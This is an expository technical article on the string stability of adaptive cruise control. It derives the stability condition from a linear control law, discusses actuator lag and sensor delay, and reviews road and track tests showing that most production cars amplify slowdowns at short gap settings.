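# String stability of adaptive cruise control and its limits as a guide to traffic performance

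## Adaptive cruise control, traffic flow and congestion

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance system that sets a car's speed from the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. On an empty road it holds the speed the driver chose, like ordinary cruise control. Behind a slower car it eases off the power or brakes, then follows at a set distance. When many cars using ACC drive in a line, or platoon, a brief slowdown at the front passes back from car to car, and the dip in speed can shrink or grow on the way. A platoon is string stable if the dip does not grow.

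Engineers can test for string stability with a handful of cars on a closed track. Road authorities care more broadly about how many cars a road carries and how often it jams. Researchers disagree about how much they can infer about either from string stability tests.

The disagreement matters in practice because ACC is now ordinary equipment. *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), a report from PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, covers nine manufacturers with about 80% of the US market. The share of their vehicles with ACC rose from 4.7% in model year 2015 to 68.2% in model year 2023. In China, 78.9% of new-energy passenger cars had ACC that works at all speeds, according to ChinaEVHome's *L2+ ADAS in 87.4% of China's New Energy Passenger Cars in Jan-April* (2026). These are shares of new cars. The penetration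 rate, which is the share of automated cars in traffic at a given moment, is lower because older cars stay on the road for years and drivers sometimes leave the system off.

### What the system measures and what the driver sets

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the international standard for adaptive cruise control, lists three inputs: the distance to vehicles ahead, the car's own motion, and the driver's commands. A radar, lidar or camera measures the distance and relative speed. The controller adjusts the engine and, in most systems, the brakes. The driver steers and must supervise throughout.

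The driver chooses a following gap and a set speed, the highest speed the car will drive under ACC. The standard expresses the gap as a time gap τ, which is the distance from the car's front to the rear of the car ahead, divided by the car's own speed. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a distance of 45 metres is a time gap of 1.5 seconds. Many papers call the time gap "time headway", a term that others reserve for the time between the fronts of successive cars, which includes a car's length. Zhou and Peng report in *Range Policy of Adaptive Cruise Control Vehicles for Improved Flow Stability* that prototype systems commonly offered settings between 1 and 2 seconds.

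Some ACC systems work down to a standstill, and others only above a minimum speed. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018-model cars, four of which had ACC that worked only above 25 mph. Drivers of those four would have had to take over in slow, dense traffic. The ISO standard also does not require ACC to react to stationary or very slow objects.

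Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds a radio link to ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC). ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2019), a separate standard for these cooperative systems, covers wireless data from the cars ahead or from the roadside, and still requires radar, lidar or a camera. A cooperative car can keep a shorter time gap because it can receive its leader's acceleration directly, whereas an ordinary ACC car detects braking only once the distance or relative speed has begun to change. The arguments about string stability and congestion mostly concern ACC without communication, and from here on "ACC" refers only to that kind.

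### The spacing policy and the control law

Every ACC system needs a spacing policy, which Zhou and Peng call a range policy, to set the following distance at each speed. The simplest policy is a constant distance, but a platoon using it is string stable only if its cars communicate, and Zhou and Peng knew of no ACC system on the market that used it. Most designs keep a constant time gap instead, so the desired distance grows in proportion to speed.

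The controller turns the policy into an acceleration. The classical version, as Kerner (2020), in *Effect of Autonomous Driving on Traffic Breakdown in Mixed Traffic Flow*, writes it, is linear. In slightly simplified notation:

a = K1(g − vτ) + K2(v_leader − v)

- a is the acceleration of the ACC car, negative when it brakes;
- g is the measured distance to the car ahead;
- v is the ACC car's own speed, and v_leader that of the car ahead;
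- τ is the time gap the driver has selected, so that vτ is the desired distance;
- K1 is the strength of the reaction to an error in distance, in units of 1/s²;
- K2 is the strength of the reaction to a difference in speed, in units of 1/s.

Gunter and colleagues use gains of K1 = 0.2 and K2 = 0.2 in an illustration. With a time gap τ of 1.5 seconds, a car at 30 m/s has a desired distance of 45 metres. If it is 40 metres behind a car doing 28 m/s, it is 5 metres too close and closing at 2 m/s, so with these gains the law gives 0.2 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−2) = −1.4 m/s², which is moderate braking. If the leader were instead doing 35 m/s, the two terms would cancel and the follower would momentarily hold its speed, despite being too close. The acceleration stays at zero only when the leader's speed is steady, the follower matches it and the distance equals vτ. Whether a platoon is string stable depends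 on K1, K2 and τ together, and the next section derives the condition.

Researchers add details to this law as needed. Gunter and colleagues include a standstill distance, so that cars do not stop bumper to bumper, and a sensor delay. Manufacturers keep their control code secret, so outsiders choose the gains that best reproduce measured driving and study the fitted equation as a model of the product.

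It also describes only a car that is following another. In *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control*, Shang and Wang (2026) add the cruise mode, in which acceleration is proportional to the difference between the set speed and the actual speed. Their model shifts smoothly from following to cruising as the distance to the car ahead grows. Most of the literature covers only following.

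### Flow, density and capacity

Three quantities describe traffic on a stretch of road. Flow, q, is the number of cars that pass a point per hour. Density, ρ, is the number of cars on a kilometre of road at one instant. Flow equals density times speed, v, or q = ρv. Twenty cars per kilometre at 100 km/h make a flow of 2,000 cars per hour.

The fundamental diagram plots flow against density. When the road is fairly empty, drivers travel at the speed they like, and each added car increases the flow. Above some density, cars slow one another down, and in heavy congestion each added car reduces the flow.

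For a lane of identical ACC cars in steady following, the flow-density diagram follows from the spacing policy. At speed v and time gap τ, each car takes up its own length L, a standstill distance A, and the distance vτ, so the density is 1/(L + A + vτ) and the flow is v/(L + A + vτ). Zhou and Peng assume cars 5 metres long and, in one of their designs, a standstill distance of 3 metres. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, each car then needs 53 metres of lane at 30 m/s, which gives about 19 cars per kilometre and 2,040 cars per hour. At 10 m/s each car needs only 23 metres, so the density more than doubles to 43 cars per kilometre, but the flow falls to about 1,570 cars per hour.

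Capacity is the largest flow a section of road can carry without congestion. On real motorways, bottlenecks such as on-ramps, off-ramps and points where lanes end limit capacity. The simulated road in *Open-Source METANET Calibration for Reproducible Freeway Traffic Macroscopic Simulation* (2026), for example, narrows from four lanes to two in order to create congestion. Traffic breakdown is the change from free to congested flow at a bottleneck.

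The flow at which traffic breaks down varies. *Probabilistic Description of Traffic Breakdowns* recounts earlier measurements near two bottlenecks on Highway 401 in Toronto, where breakdown occurred at random over a wide range of volumes. *Empirical Features of Spontaneous and Induced Traffic Breakdowns in Free Flow* (2015) gives similar evidence from the German A5 motorway, where breakdown occurred on 56 days at an on-ramp and on 89 at an off-ramp, and its probability rose with the flow. Researchers therefore speak of a breakdown probability, the share of repeated observations, at one flow and over one period, in which breakdown occurs. *Traffic Network Optimum Principle* (2010) obtains it in simulation by repeating the run 40 times at each flow and counting the breakdowns.

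The probability of breakdown depends on the length of the interval as well as the flow, so two probabilities are comparable only if they refer to the same length of time. The Toronto probabilities were for intervals of 5 and 15 minutes. Over single minutes, the probability was negligible at all but the highest volumes.

Researchers disagree about what this randomness means for capacity. In the standard view, as Kerner describes it, a bottleneck has one capacity at any moment, perhaps a randomly varying one, and traffic must break down once the flow exceeds it. Kerner, a physicist who has studied the subject for decades, holds that a bottleneck has a range of capacities at any moment. Within that range, free flow is metastable, meaning that it survives small disturbances but breaks down after a large enough one.

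### Moving waves and congestion at a bottleneck

Drivers use "traffic jam" for two things that behave differently. One is the stop-and-go wave, a band of slow or standing cars that moves upstream as cars accelerate away from its front one after another and others arrive at its rear. These waves move at 10 to 20 km/h, and *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) shows one that travelled as far as 50 km.

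The speed at which congestion waves move backwards varies little. *Beyond Lanes* (2026) reports 3.7 to 4.6 m/s, or 13 to 16 km/h, in traffic that does not keep to lanes. In traffic-flow theory, a small change in density travels at the slope of the fundamental diagram, which is −(L + A)/τ for congested ACC cars. For the lane of ACC cars above, where L + A is 8 metres and τ is 1.5 seconds, this gives a similar backward speed of 5.3 m/s, about 19 km/h.

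The other kind of jam stays in one place. After a breakdown at an on-ramp, a queue forms behind the ramp. Its tail may lengthen or shorten with demand, but its downstream end, where drivers get back up to speed, remains at the ramp. Kerner uses the downstream end to distinguish the two kinds. A wide moving jam keeps travelling upstream at the same average speed even through a bottleneck, whereas the downstream end of the other kind is often fixed at the bottleneck.

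Stop-and-go waves and congestion at bottlenecks can cause each other. A wave that reaches a busy on-ramp may set off a breakdown there, which Kerner calls an induced breakdown, as opposed to a spontaneous one. Waves can also form inside the slow traffic behind a bottleneck. Both kinds of jam reduce throughput. According to He and colleagues, the flow out of a stop-and-go wave can be up to 25% below capacity.

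Engineers treat traffic waves and the bottlenecks that trigger jams as separate problems. The review by He and colleagues covers ways to dissolve existing waves and explicitly excludes work on the ramps and lane drops that trigger jams. String stability concerns a disturbance passing from car to car, so it applies most directly to waves.

### What counts as good performance

At least four measures of traffic performance are in use, and a study that finds ACC "improves traffic" may have looked at only one. Capacity, or throughput, is how many cars can get through in a given time. Breakdown probability is the chance that traffic at a given flow will become congested. The size of speed waves reflects how rough the ride is and affects fuel use and safety. Delay is the extra time a trip takes, and is probably what drivers notice most.

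Smoother driving could reduce emissions without reducing delay. In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) used nine weeks of weekday peak traffic data from Interstate 24 near Nashville. For each car's path, they computed a smoother one with the same start, end and travel time. The smoothed car could never get ahead of the real one or fall more than a tenth of a mile behind it. Estimated CO2 emissions from passenger cars fell by 10 to 14%, depending on the lane, while delay stayed the same because the calculation held it constant. These are potential savings that were not measured in actual driving. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that on a real road, a gap of that size may tempt other drivers to cut in.

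When road operators tried variable speed limits on 14 km of the Dutch A12, the lower limits removed some stop-and-go waves but in other cases set off secondary ones, according to He and colleagues. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, describes a study of cooperative systems in which freeway congestion fell but travel time rose.

Shang and Wang's analysis of ACC finds a trade-off among safety, throughput and string stability. In their model, a car that switches from following to cruise mode at a shorter distance can settle closer to its leader than the selected time gap. This lets more cars through per hour, but safety limits the gain. In the best cases, their simulations gave 58.6% more throughput and 39.7% less speed variation than the setting they attribute to commercial cars.

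### From a platoon to a road

A platoon test reduces traffic to one lane of cars in a fixed order. In the tests by Gunter and colleagues, an ACC car followed a lead car that drove a prescribed speed profile, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph and holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. In the larger test, seven ACC cars of the same make and model followed a leader that slowed down. No car merged or changed lanes, and no human driver controlled the speed of any following car.

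On a motorway, a car joining from an on-ramp may enter the gap that the car behind was keeping from the car ahead. Ji and colleagues note that lane changes are well documented as triggers and amplifiers of speed waves. For years to come, most platoons will be short and formed by chance in what researchers call mixed flow, where a few automated cars are scattered among human drivers who choose their own gaps and do not react according to a linear law.

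Kerner's simulations place ACC cars at random among simulated human drivers on a single-lane road with an on-ramp. They include only ACC cars whose parameters would make a platoon of them string stable, so any harm those cars do at the ramp must have a cause other than string instability. Researchers disagree about whether the cars do any harm, and whether the result would hold with a different model of the human drivers.

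## The string-stability condition and what it guarantees

A line of identical ACC cars is travelling at a steady speed, each at its desired distance from the car ahead, when the lead car's speed begins to rise and fall slightly. A short calculation shows which combinations of gains and time gap keep these speed changes from growing as they pass back through the line.

A platoon can fail this test even though every car in it is well behaved. Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis (2026), in *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees*, note that with positive gains the whole platoon always settles behind a leader at constant speed. A string-unstable platoon settles too, but Stüdli, Seron and Middleton (2017) explain in *Network Systems and String Stability* that the disturbance gets larger with the length of the string before it dies away.

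### From the control law to the transfer function

Write u for the follower's departure from the steady speed and u_l for the leader's. The distance between them changes at the rate u_l − u, so differentiating the control law once with respect to time removes the distance from the equation. With a prime for a rate of change:

u″ = K1(u_l − u − τu′) + K2(u_l′ − u′)

A fixed standstill distance drops out at this step, so it has no effect on string stability.

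The Laplace transform turns this differential equation into algebra by replacing each rate of change with a multiplication by a variable s. With the follower's terms on the left and the leader's on the right, the equation becomes

(s² + (K2 + K1τ)s + K1)·U = (K2s + K1)·U_l

and dividing gives the transfer function:

G(s) = U/U_l = (K2s + K1) / (s² + (K2 + K1τ)s + K1)

For a steady oscillation, s equals jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is the angular frequency in radians per second. An oscillation that repeats every T seconds has ω = 2π/T. The magnitude |G(jω)| is the size of the follower's speed swing divided by the size of the leader's. A magnitude of 0.9 means the follower's swing is 10% smaller than the leader's. *String Stability of Heterogeneous Platoons with Non-connected Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that in a platoon of identical cars, errors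 in distance pass back by the same transfer function. One test therefore covers both speed and distance in such a platoon.

### The condition

The squared magnitude is

|G(jω)|² = (K1² + K2²ω²) / ((K1 − ω²)² + (K2 + K1τ)²ω²)

String stability requires this to be at most 1 at every frequency, which means that the numerator may not exceed the denominator. Expanding the denominator, cancelling the terms that appear on both sides and dividing the rest by ω² leaves

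ω² ≥ K1(2 − 2K2τ − K1τ²)

Fast oscillations satisfy this easily. Slow ones are the hard case, because ω² can be as close to zero as one likes. The inequality therefore holds at all frequencies only if the right-hand side is zero or negative, and since K1 is positive, that means

K1τ² + 2K2τ ≥ 2, or equivalently K2 ≥ (2 − K1τ²)/(2τ)

In *Physics of Automated-Driving Vehicular Traffic* (2023), Kerner credits this condition to Liang and Peng (1999). It appears in several notations; Shang and Wang, for example, compare K2τ + ½K1τ² with 1, which is the same inequality divided by two.

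String stability depends on the response to slow oscillations because a follower eventually matches any very gradual change of speed, which makes |G| exactly 1 at zero frequency, whatever the gains. The condition determines whether |G| falls below 1 or rises above it as the frequency increases from zero.

The climb occurs because the follower reacts late. When the leader slows, the distance shrinks before the follower has slowed as much, so the follower must drive more slowly than the leader for a while to recover that distance. Under a constant-time-gap policy, the desired distance also shrinks as the follower slows, which leaves less distance to recover, and a longer time gap strengthens this effect. A larger K2 helps because the follower responds to the speed difference before a large distance error builds up. Under a constant-distance policy, τ is zero, so the left-hand side of the condition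 is also zero and no choice of gains can satisfy it, which is why constant-distance platoons need communication.

### Ten cars with two sets of gains

Suppose ten ACC cars follow a leader whose speed swings 1 m/s either side of 25 m/s, once every 13 seconds. With K1 = 0.3, K2 = 0.6 and a time gap of 1.3 seconds, the smallest permissible K2 is (2 − 0.3 × 1.69)/2.6, or about 0.57, and the platoon narrowly passes. With K1 = 0.5, K2 = 0.2 and a time gap of 1.1 seconds, the threshold is (2 − 0.5 × 1.21)/2.2, or about 0.63, and the platoon fails by a wide margin. The transfer function gives these speed swings once the oscillation has settled into a regular pattern:

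| Speed swing, m/s either side of 25 | K1 = 0.3, K2 = 0.6, τ = 1.3 s | K1 = 0.5, K2 = 0.2, τ = 1.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1st follower | 0.86 | 1.13 |
| 3rd follower | 0.64 | 1.45 |
| 5th follower | 0.48 | 1.86 |
| 10th follower | 0.23 | 3.46 |

A small fluctuation in speed that grows by 13% per car becomes a swing between about 21.5 and 28.5 m/s by the tenth car. In a test with only one follower, the same growth rate looks harmless.

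The failing platoon amplifies oscillations with periods longer than about 9 seconds, most strongly at roughly the 13-second period, and damps faster ones. Slower oscillations change less in both platoons. If the leader's speed rises and falls once a minute, the speed swing at the tenth car is 11% larger than the leader's in the failing platoon and only 2% smaller in the passing one. A platoon that barely meets the condition can therefore pass a slow wave through many cars with little reduction.

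The driver's choice of time gap can change whether a platoon is string stable. With the gains fixed, the passing platoon needs a time gap of at least 1.27 seconds, so choosing 1.2 seconds would make it string unstable. The failing platoon would become string stable at 1.64 seconds. The earlier braking example, with K1 and K2 both at 0.2 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, also fails the condition, because K2 would have to be at least 0.52.

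### Actuator lag and sensor delay

The calculation so far assumes that a car produces the commanded acceleration at once. Real engines and brakes take time. The usual model is a first-order lag, written here as ℓ: after a sudden change in the command, the car has made about 63% of the change ℓ seconds later. This adds a term ℓs³ to the denominator of G, and the same steps as before lead to a longer requirement:

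ℓ²ω⁴ + (1 − 2ℓ(K2 + K1τ))ω² + K1(K1τ² + 2K2τ − 2) ≥ 0

At very low frequencies only the last term matters, and it reduces to the original condition, which requires high gains. The middle term becomes negative when K2 + K1τ exceeds 1/(2ℓ), so keeping it nonnegative requires low gains. Both requirements can be met only if the time gap τ is at least 2ℓ, because K1τ² + 2K2τ must be at least 2 but cannot exceed 2τ(K2 + K1τ), which in turn cannot exceed τ/ℓ. Some gains satisfy the full condition even with a negative middle term, because the other two terms outweigh it, but the same bound on τ applies.

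Zhou and Peng state the bound as a time gap of at least twice the lag, and put the lag at 0.5 to 1.0 seconds, depending on speed and the car's power-to-weight ratio. The minimum time gap is then 1 to 2 seconds, the same range that prototype systems offered as settings. A car with a 1.0-second lag could therefore be string stable only at the longest setting.

Meeting the bound is necessary for string stability but does not guarantee it. The passing platoon above, with its time gap of 1.3 seconds, remains string stable with a lag of 0.5 seconds. With a lag of 0.6 seconds, the bound is 1.2 seconds and the platoon still meets it, but it slightly amplifies oscillations with a period of about 12 seconds.

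Vegamoor, Darbha and Rajagopal (2019), in *A Review of Automatic Vehicle Following Systems*, illustrate the bound with a simulated platoon that has a lag of 0.5 seconds and so needs a time gap of at least 1 second. The leader brakes hard for one second and then holds its new speed. At a time gap of 1.2 seconds, the spacing errors shrink from the first follower to the third and the fifth, and at 0.7 seconds they grow. The simulation does not isolate the effect of the lag, because with the gains they chose, K1 = 1 and K2 = 0.8, a time gap of 0.7 seconds fails the lag-free condition too. With the lag, no other gains could have made the platoon string stable at that time gap.

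Engineers have tried to avoid the bound by feeding the car's own acceleration back into the controller. Zhou and Peng's controller removes the link between lag and time gap if the designer knows the lag exactly. In one slow-reacting version, the platoon stays string stable even when the true lag is twice the estimate. Vegamoor and colleagues are sceptical because the formula for this kind of feedback seems to allow arbitrarily short time gaps, which cannot be right, since a time gap of zero means keeping a constant distance. The contradiction disappears when a small delay in measuring acceleration is included, because the delay makes the car itself unstable once the feedback gain exceeds 1. By their formula, this limit on the gain means that feedback can at most halve the minimum time gap. Wang and colleagues leave acceleration out of their controller because on-board measurements of it are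 noisy.

Sensor delay is a separate problem. A radar needs time to sample and filter its signal, so the controller acts on a picture of the road that is slightly out of date. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, a platoon with lag ℓ and sensor delay ξ is string stable if it meets the original condition and also

1 − 2(K2 + K1τ)(ℓ + ξ) + 2K1ℓξ > 0

Some platoons that fail this inequality can still be stable by a second route. In both cases, raising the gains helps up to a point and then destabilises the platoon, whereas in the ideal model higher gains always help. With a lag and a delay of 0.2 seconds each and a time gap of 1.0 second, a platoon can meet both this inequality and the original condition only if K2 is fairly high and K1 is low.

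A sensor delay also does more harm than an actuator lag of equal length. Both make slow oscillations worse, but a lag filters out fast oscillations because the car responds too slowly to follow them, while a delay passes them on late and at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that analyses that omit either effect can make a controller look better than it is.

### Bounded errors, energy and peaks

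Researchers have used the term "string stability" for several different properties. The condition derived above establishes one of them directly.

The classic definition goes back to Chu and was generalised by Swaroop and Hedrick (1996) in *String Stability of Interconnected Systems*. It requires all errors to stay below a chosen ceiling for all time, provided that every car's initial error is below some limit, and that limit must not depend on the number of cars. An error may therefore grow from one car to the next, as long as it stays under the ceiling however long the string becomes. Swaroop's doctoral thesis (1997), which has the same title, applied the idea to platoons on automated highways.

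The frequency test concerns the signal energy of a deviation, which is its square added up over time. If |G(jω)| is at most 1 at every frequency, no follower's deviation has more energy than that of the car ahead. This property is L2 string stability, and Theodosis and colleagues give Liang and Peng's inequality as the necessary and sufficient condition for it.

The risk of collision depends more on an error's largest value than on its total energy, since a long, low error and a short, sharp one can have the same energy. L∞ string stability concerns the largest value. *On L∞ string stability of nonlinear bidirectional asymmetric heterogeneous platoon systems* (2018) likewise connects L2 with energy dissipation and L∞ with overshoot, and hence with collisions. Stüdli and colleagues reproduce an example in which each car responds faster than the one ahead. The error peaks rise as the string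 lengthens, but they also die away faster, so the energy stays bounded.

For cars with linear dynamics, if a disturbance's peak is guaranteed not to grow from leader to follower, its energy is too, but the converse is false. Vegamoor and colleagues explain this using the impulse response, which is the follower's reaction to a single brief, sharp disturbance from the leader. When the energy does not grow, the follower's peak cannot exceed the leader's if the impulse response never changes sign, but it can if the response does change sign.

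If the leader of the passing platoon slows by 5 m/s and holds the new speed, the first follower slows by 5.08 m/s about seven seconds later before recovering, an overshoot of 1.6%. This overshoot is trivial for one car, but it means the platoon satisfies the energy version of string stability without satisfying the peak version.

Theodosis and colleagues offer two inequalities for designers who want more than the energy guarantee. The first, (K1τ + K2)² ≥ 4K1, rules out an oscillating response but is not enough on its own. A car with K1 = 0.01, K2 = 0.3 and a time gap of 1 second satisfies it but fails the energy condition, and a platoon that amplifies energy must also amplify some peaks. The second, K2τ ≥ 1, is simpler and is sufficient for both the energy and peak versions of string stability. At a time gap of 1.3 seconds, it requires K2 to be at least 0.77, compared with 0.57 for energy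 alone.

Even the energy condition gives some protection against large peaks. Vegamoor and colleagues show that if the leader's acceleration is bounded and has finite energy, the largest spacing error anywhere in the string stays below a limit that does not depend on the string's length. A peak may still grow somewhat from one car to the next, but not indefinitely.

All these results assume that only the lead car is disturbed, but on a road, hills, wind and sensor noise disturb every car. *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (2018) defines stricter versions of string stability for such cases. One requires the errors to stay bounded when added up over the whole string, and another allows a separate disturbance on every car. L2 string stability is necessary for both but not sufficient for either.

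### Car by car or from head to tail

Measures of string stability also differ in which cars they compare. The strict version, in the terms of Stüdli and colleagues, compares every car with the one directly ahead. The head-to-tail gain compares the last car only with the first. In a line of linear ACC cars, it is the product of all the followers' gains.

If every car has a gain of at most 1, so does the whole string. For identical cars the reverse also holds, since multiplying a number above 1 by itself only makes it larger. The reverse need not hold when the cars differ. Suppose a car with the failing gains follows the lead car, and cars with the passing gains follow behind it. One car with the passing gains is enough to offset the amplification of the 13-second oscillation, because 1.132 × 0.864 is about 0.98. The two cars together still slightly amplify a one-minute oscillation, and it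 takes nine cars with the passing gains to bring the head-to-tail gain down to 1 or less at every frequency. Even then, the first of those nine follows a car whose speed swings more than the lead car's.

A good head-to-tail gain therefore does not show that every car in between has a smooth ride. It is still a natural measure for strings that include human drivers, because nobody can require each driver to pass the test.

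Measuring only the last car can also mislead when cars react to the car behind them as well as the one ahead, as in some experimental designs. In an example from Stüdli and colleagues, a disturbance that starts at the front does not grow as it travels backward, but one that starts at the back grows as it travels forward. This cannot happen with ordinary ACC, which responds only to what is ahead.

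### What the condition guarantees

Stated exactly, if an ACC car meets the condition, no steady oscillation in speed is larger in that car than in the car ahead, and no disturbance gains energy as it passes. In a platoon of identical cars the same is true of errors in distance. The mathematics is beyond dispute, but it rests on several assumptions:

- The disturbance is small. No car reaches its limits of braking or acceleration, comes to a stop or hits its set speed. In the failing platoon, the formula gives the twentieth follower a swing of 12 m/s either way, by which point real cars would long since have left the range in which it applies.
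- Each car responds linearly, with gains that do not change. When Zhou and Peng design a spacing policy in which the desired distance rises with the square of speed, their proof of string stability holds only for small variations around one speed.
- The lag and the sensor delay are negligible, or the calculation includes them.
- The cars are identical, or the analyst knows each car's settings and its place in the line. In strings of different cars, Wang and colleagues find that the tests for speed and for distance no longer agree. Order can matter as well. According to preliminary results that Vegamoor and colleagues describe, spacing errors shrink along a string in which each driver has chosen a shorter time gap than the driver ahead, and grow most when each has chosen a longer one.
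- The line stays the same, with no cars entering or leaving it.

Zhou and Peng write that in a string-stable platoon, a distance error that causes no crash near the front will cause none further back. That would follow if their test limited the peak error, but it limits only the energy of the error signal.

Neither version prevents the first follower from hitting the leader if the follower starts too close or the leader brakes hard enough. Theodosis and colleagues prove that under stricter conditions, with K2τ at least 1 and each car starting with at least its desired distance, the cars never collide or roll backwards, whatever the leader does. For some gains, they can relax the starting-distance requirement, but they give no guarantee for cars that start outside the range they specify. Their proof also assumes that a car can brake as hard as the control law requires.

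String stability does not guarantee throughput either, and a designer can easily trade one for the other. Lengthening the failing platoon's time gap from 1.1 to 1.64 seconds makes it string stable without changing the controller. At 30 m/s, with 8 metres allowed for each car and its standstill distance, the longer gap cuts the flow from about 2,630 to 1,890 cars per hour.

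## Whether production cars meet the condition

Some researchers fit K1, K2 and the time gap to recorded driving and test the fitted model, while others measure directly whether a slowdown grows along a line of cars. At short gap settings, both methods have found amplification in nearly every car model tested. Results at longer settings are mixed.

### Seven models from 2018

Gunter and colleagues tested seven cars from two unnamed manufacturers. Four were from the first manufacturer: a full-size sedan, a compact sedan, a hybrid compact hatchback and a compact SUV. The other three were SUVs of different sizes from the second.

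Each car followed a lead car whose driver used ordinary cruise control to hold exact speeds. Besides alternating between two speeds, the lead car sped up and slowed down in 5 mph steps, between 35 and 55 mph and between 65 and 75 mph. It also made sudden dips in speed of 6 to 20 mph, each lasting five seconds. GPS receivers on both cars recorded position and speed over more than 1,200 miles of driving.

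Gunter and colleagues then looked for the values of K1, K2, time gap, standstill distance and sensor delay that brought a simulated follower's speed closest to the recorded one. This kind of search can stop at a mediocre fit, so they ran it 100 times from different starting points and kept the best result. They fitted the shortest and longest gap settings separately.

The fitted K1 ranged from 0.015 to 0.064 per second squared, K2 from 0.104 to 0.293 per second, the time gap from 0.72 to 2.20 seconds and the delay from 0.1 to 1.0 seconds. All seven models were string unstable at both settings. Small fitting errors would not change this result. The condition requires K1τ² + 2K2τ to be at least 2, and a hypothetical car with the highest K1, the highest K2 and the longest time gap in those ranges would reach only 1.6. The sensor delay makes the condition harder to meet.

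All seven models failed the condition, but disturbances grew faster in some than in others. In simulated platoons at the shortest following setting, a 6 mph slowdown by the leader led to a collision at the seventh vehicle for three of the models and at the eighth for the hybrid hatchback. The simulation left out automatic emergency braking, which real cars have. For every model, the disturbance grew more slowly at the longest setting than at the shortest.

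To test the models, the team drove seven of the full-size sedans in a line, all at the shortest setting, behind a computer-controlled lead vehicle. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, and the last one fell below 25 mph, where its ACC disengaged and the driver took over. The disturbance grew from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average of about 23% per car. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives its final size as 19 mph, but that is the increase.

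The fitted model had predicted a milder outcome, with the last car slowing only to about 31 mph. If anything, the calibration understates the instability, at least for this sedan. The platoon test was a single run with one kind of car, which was also the one the equation fitted best. The equation fitted the hybrid hatchback worst, because that car brakes well but accelerates weakly, and a linear law uses the same gains for braking and accelerating.

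### Ten cars on two tracks in Hungary

In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) measured disturbances directly, without the fitting step. They ran the tests at the ZalaZONE proving ground in October 2019, using ten cars of model years 2016 to 2019: three Teslas (Models S, X and 3), a Mercedes GLE, a Jaguar I-Pace, a BMW i3, an Audi e-tron, an Audi A4, a Toyota RAV4 and a Mazda 3. The cars drove in a line, in several different orders.

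On the first day they circled a nearly flat platform 300 metres across, behind a robotic Smart car. The Smart braked at 3 m/s² from 30 or 40 km/h to a lower speed, then accelerated back at 1 m/s². On the second day the cars followed a leader on cruise control around a course with bends and slopes, and nobody braked on purpose. The team compared the size of each disturbance at the last car with its size at the first follower:

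| Gap setting | Nearly flat circle | Course with slopes and bends |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | More than doubled | Grew, more than at any other setting |
| Medium | Stayed about the same | Not tested |
| Longest | Fell by almost half | Grew among the first cars, then levelled off |
| Shortest, but longest for two cars in the middle | Not tested | Grew slightly less than with all cars at the shortest |

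On the second track, a small disturbance was enough to start a wave. The worst spot was a dip where a downhill stretch turned uphill, although the leader's speed hardly changed there. In one run at the shortest setting, the first car slowed from 30 to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h. The hill acted on every car in the line, not only the leader, and the linear condition does not cover this case.

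Ciuffo and colleagues also compared each car with the one directly ahead of it. The RAV4 appeared to damp disturbances at every setting on both tracks. The Mercedes and the Mazda seemed to cause most of the instability at the longest setting on the hilly course. The team warns against reading this as a ranking of brands, because a car's result may depend on its position in the line. They had expected electric cars to do better, since electric motors respond faster, but found no difference.

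The paper states that its results "leave no doubts" about the string instability of commercial ACC. That is too strong for the longest time-gap setting, at which the platoon damped most of the disturbances on the flat track. But the flat-track results make the cars look a little better than they are. At 30 km/h, time gaps reached 2 seconds or more at the shortest setting and more than 4 seconds at the longest, and they varied less at higher speeds. Good behaviour with a 4-second gap in slow traffic is weak evidence about the same car at 110 km/h. The platoon also never quite settled before each test, partly because of the platform's 1% slope and partly because the drivers kept correcting the steering.

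### One car at two gap settings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined the gap setting more closely in *Car-following behavior characteristics of adaptive cruise control vehicles based on empirical experiments*. On public roads in light traffic, two electric cars of the same model, built in 2018 and 2019, followed a human driver who slowed by 5 or 10 mph and then sped up again. The team varied the starting speed (35, 45 or 65 mph), the length of the slowdown and how hard the driver braked, and obtained 93 usable runs.

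At the shortest of the seven gap settings, the first ACC car usually slowed down more than its leader, by 0.43 m/s on average at low speed. At the third setting it usually slowed down less, by 0.39 m/s on average at high speed. The amplification increased when the leader braked harder. The team did not use the longest setting because other drivers kept cutting in, which is presumably also one reason many owners avoid it.

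The fitted time gaps were very short, at 0.49 and 0.84 seconds, but the car also kept a large fixed distance, so it was not tailgating. At 65 mph and the shortest setting, the total gap is roughly 0.9 seconds if the car is 5 metres long. However, a fixed distance does not improve string stability. With a time gap of 0.84 seconds and a low K1, the linear condition would require a K2 of about 1.2, four times the highest value that Gunter and colleagues found in any car.

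So the car probably fails the condition at the third setting too, even though it damped most of the slowdowns. A string-unstable car amplifies slow oscillations but can still damp fast ones, and a short slowdown contains a good deal of fast motion. A disturbance that keeps growing from car to car shows that a platoon fails the condition, but damping in a few dozen runs shows only that the platoon can damp disturbances of that shape and size. The same reservation applies to the long-gap results from Hungary.

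### Tests of newer cars

The other road tests also found instability. In one described by Li and colleagues, Dutch researchers drove seven ACC cars from four manufacturers for 500 km on public roads. Other drivers kept breaking up the line by changing lanes, and whenever it was longer than three or four cars, it became unstable enough to risk collisions. In a European test of five different models, the platoon amplified every disturbance.

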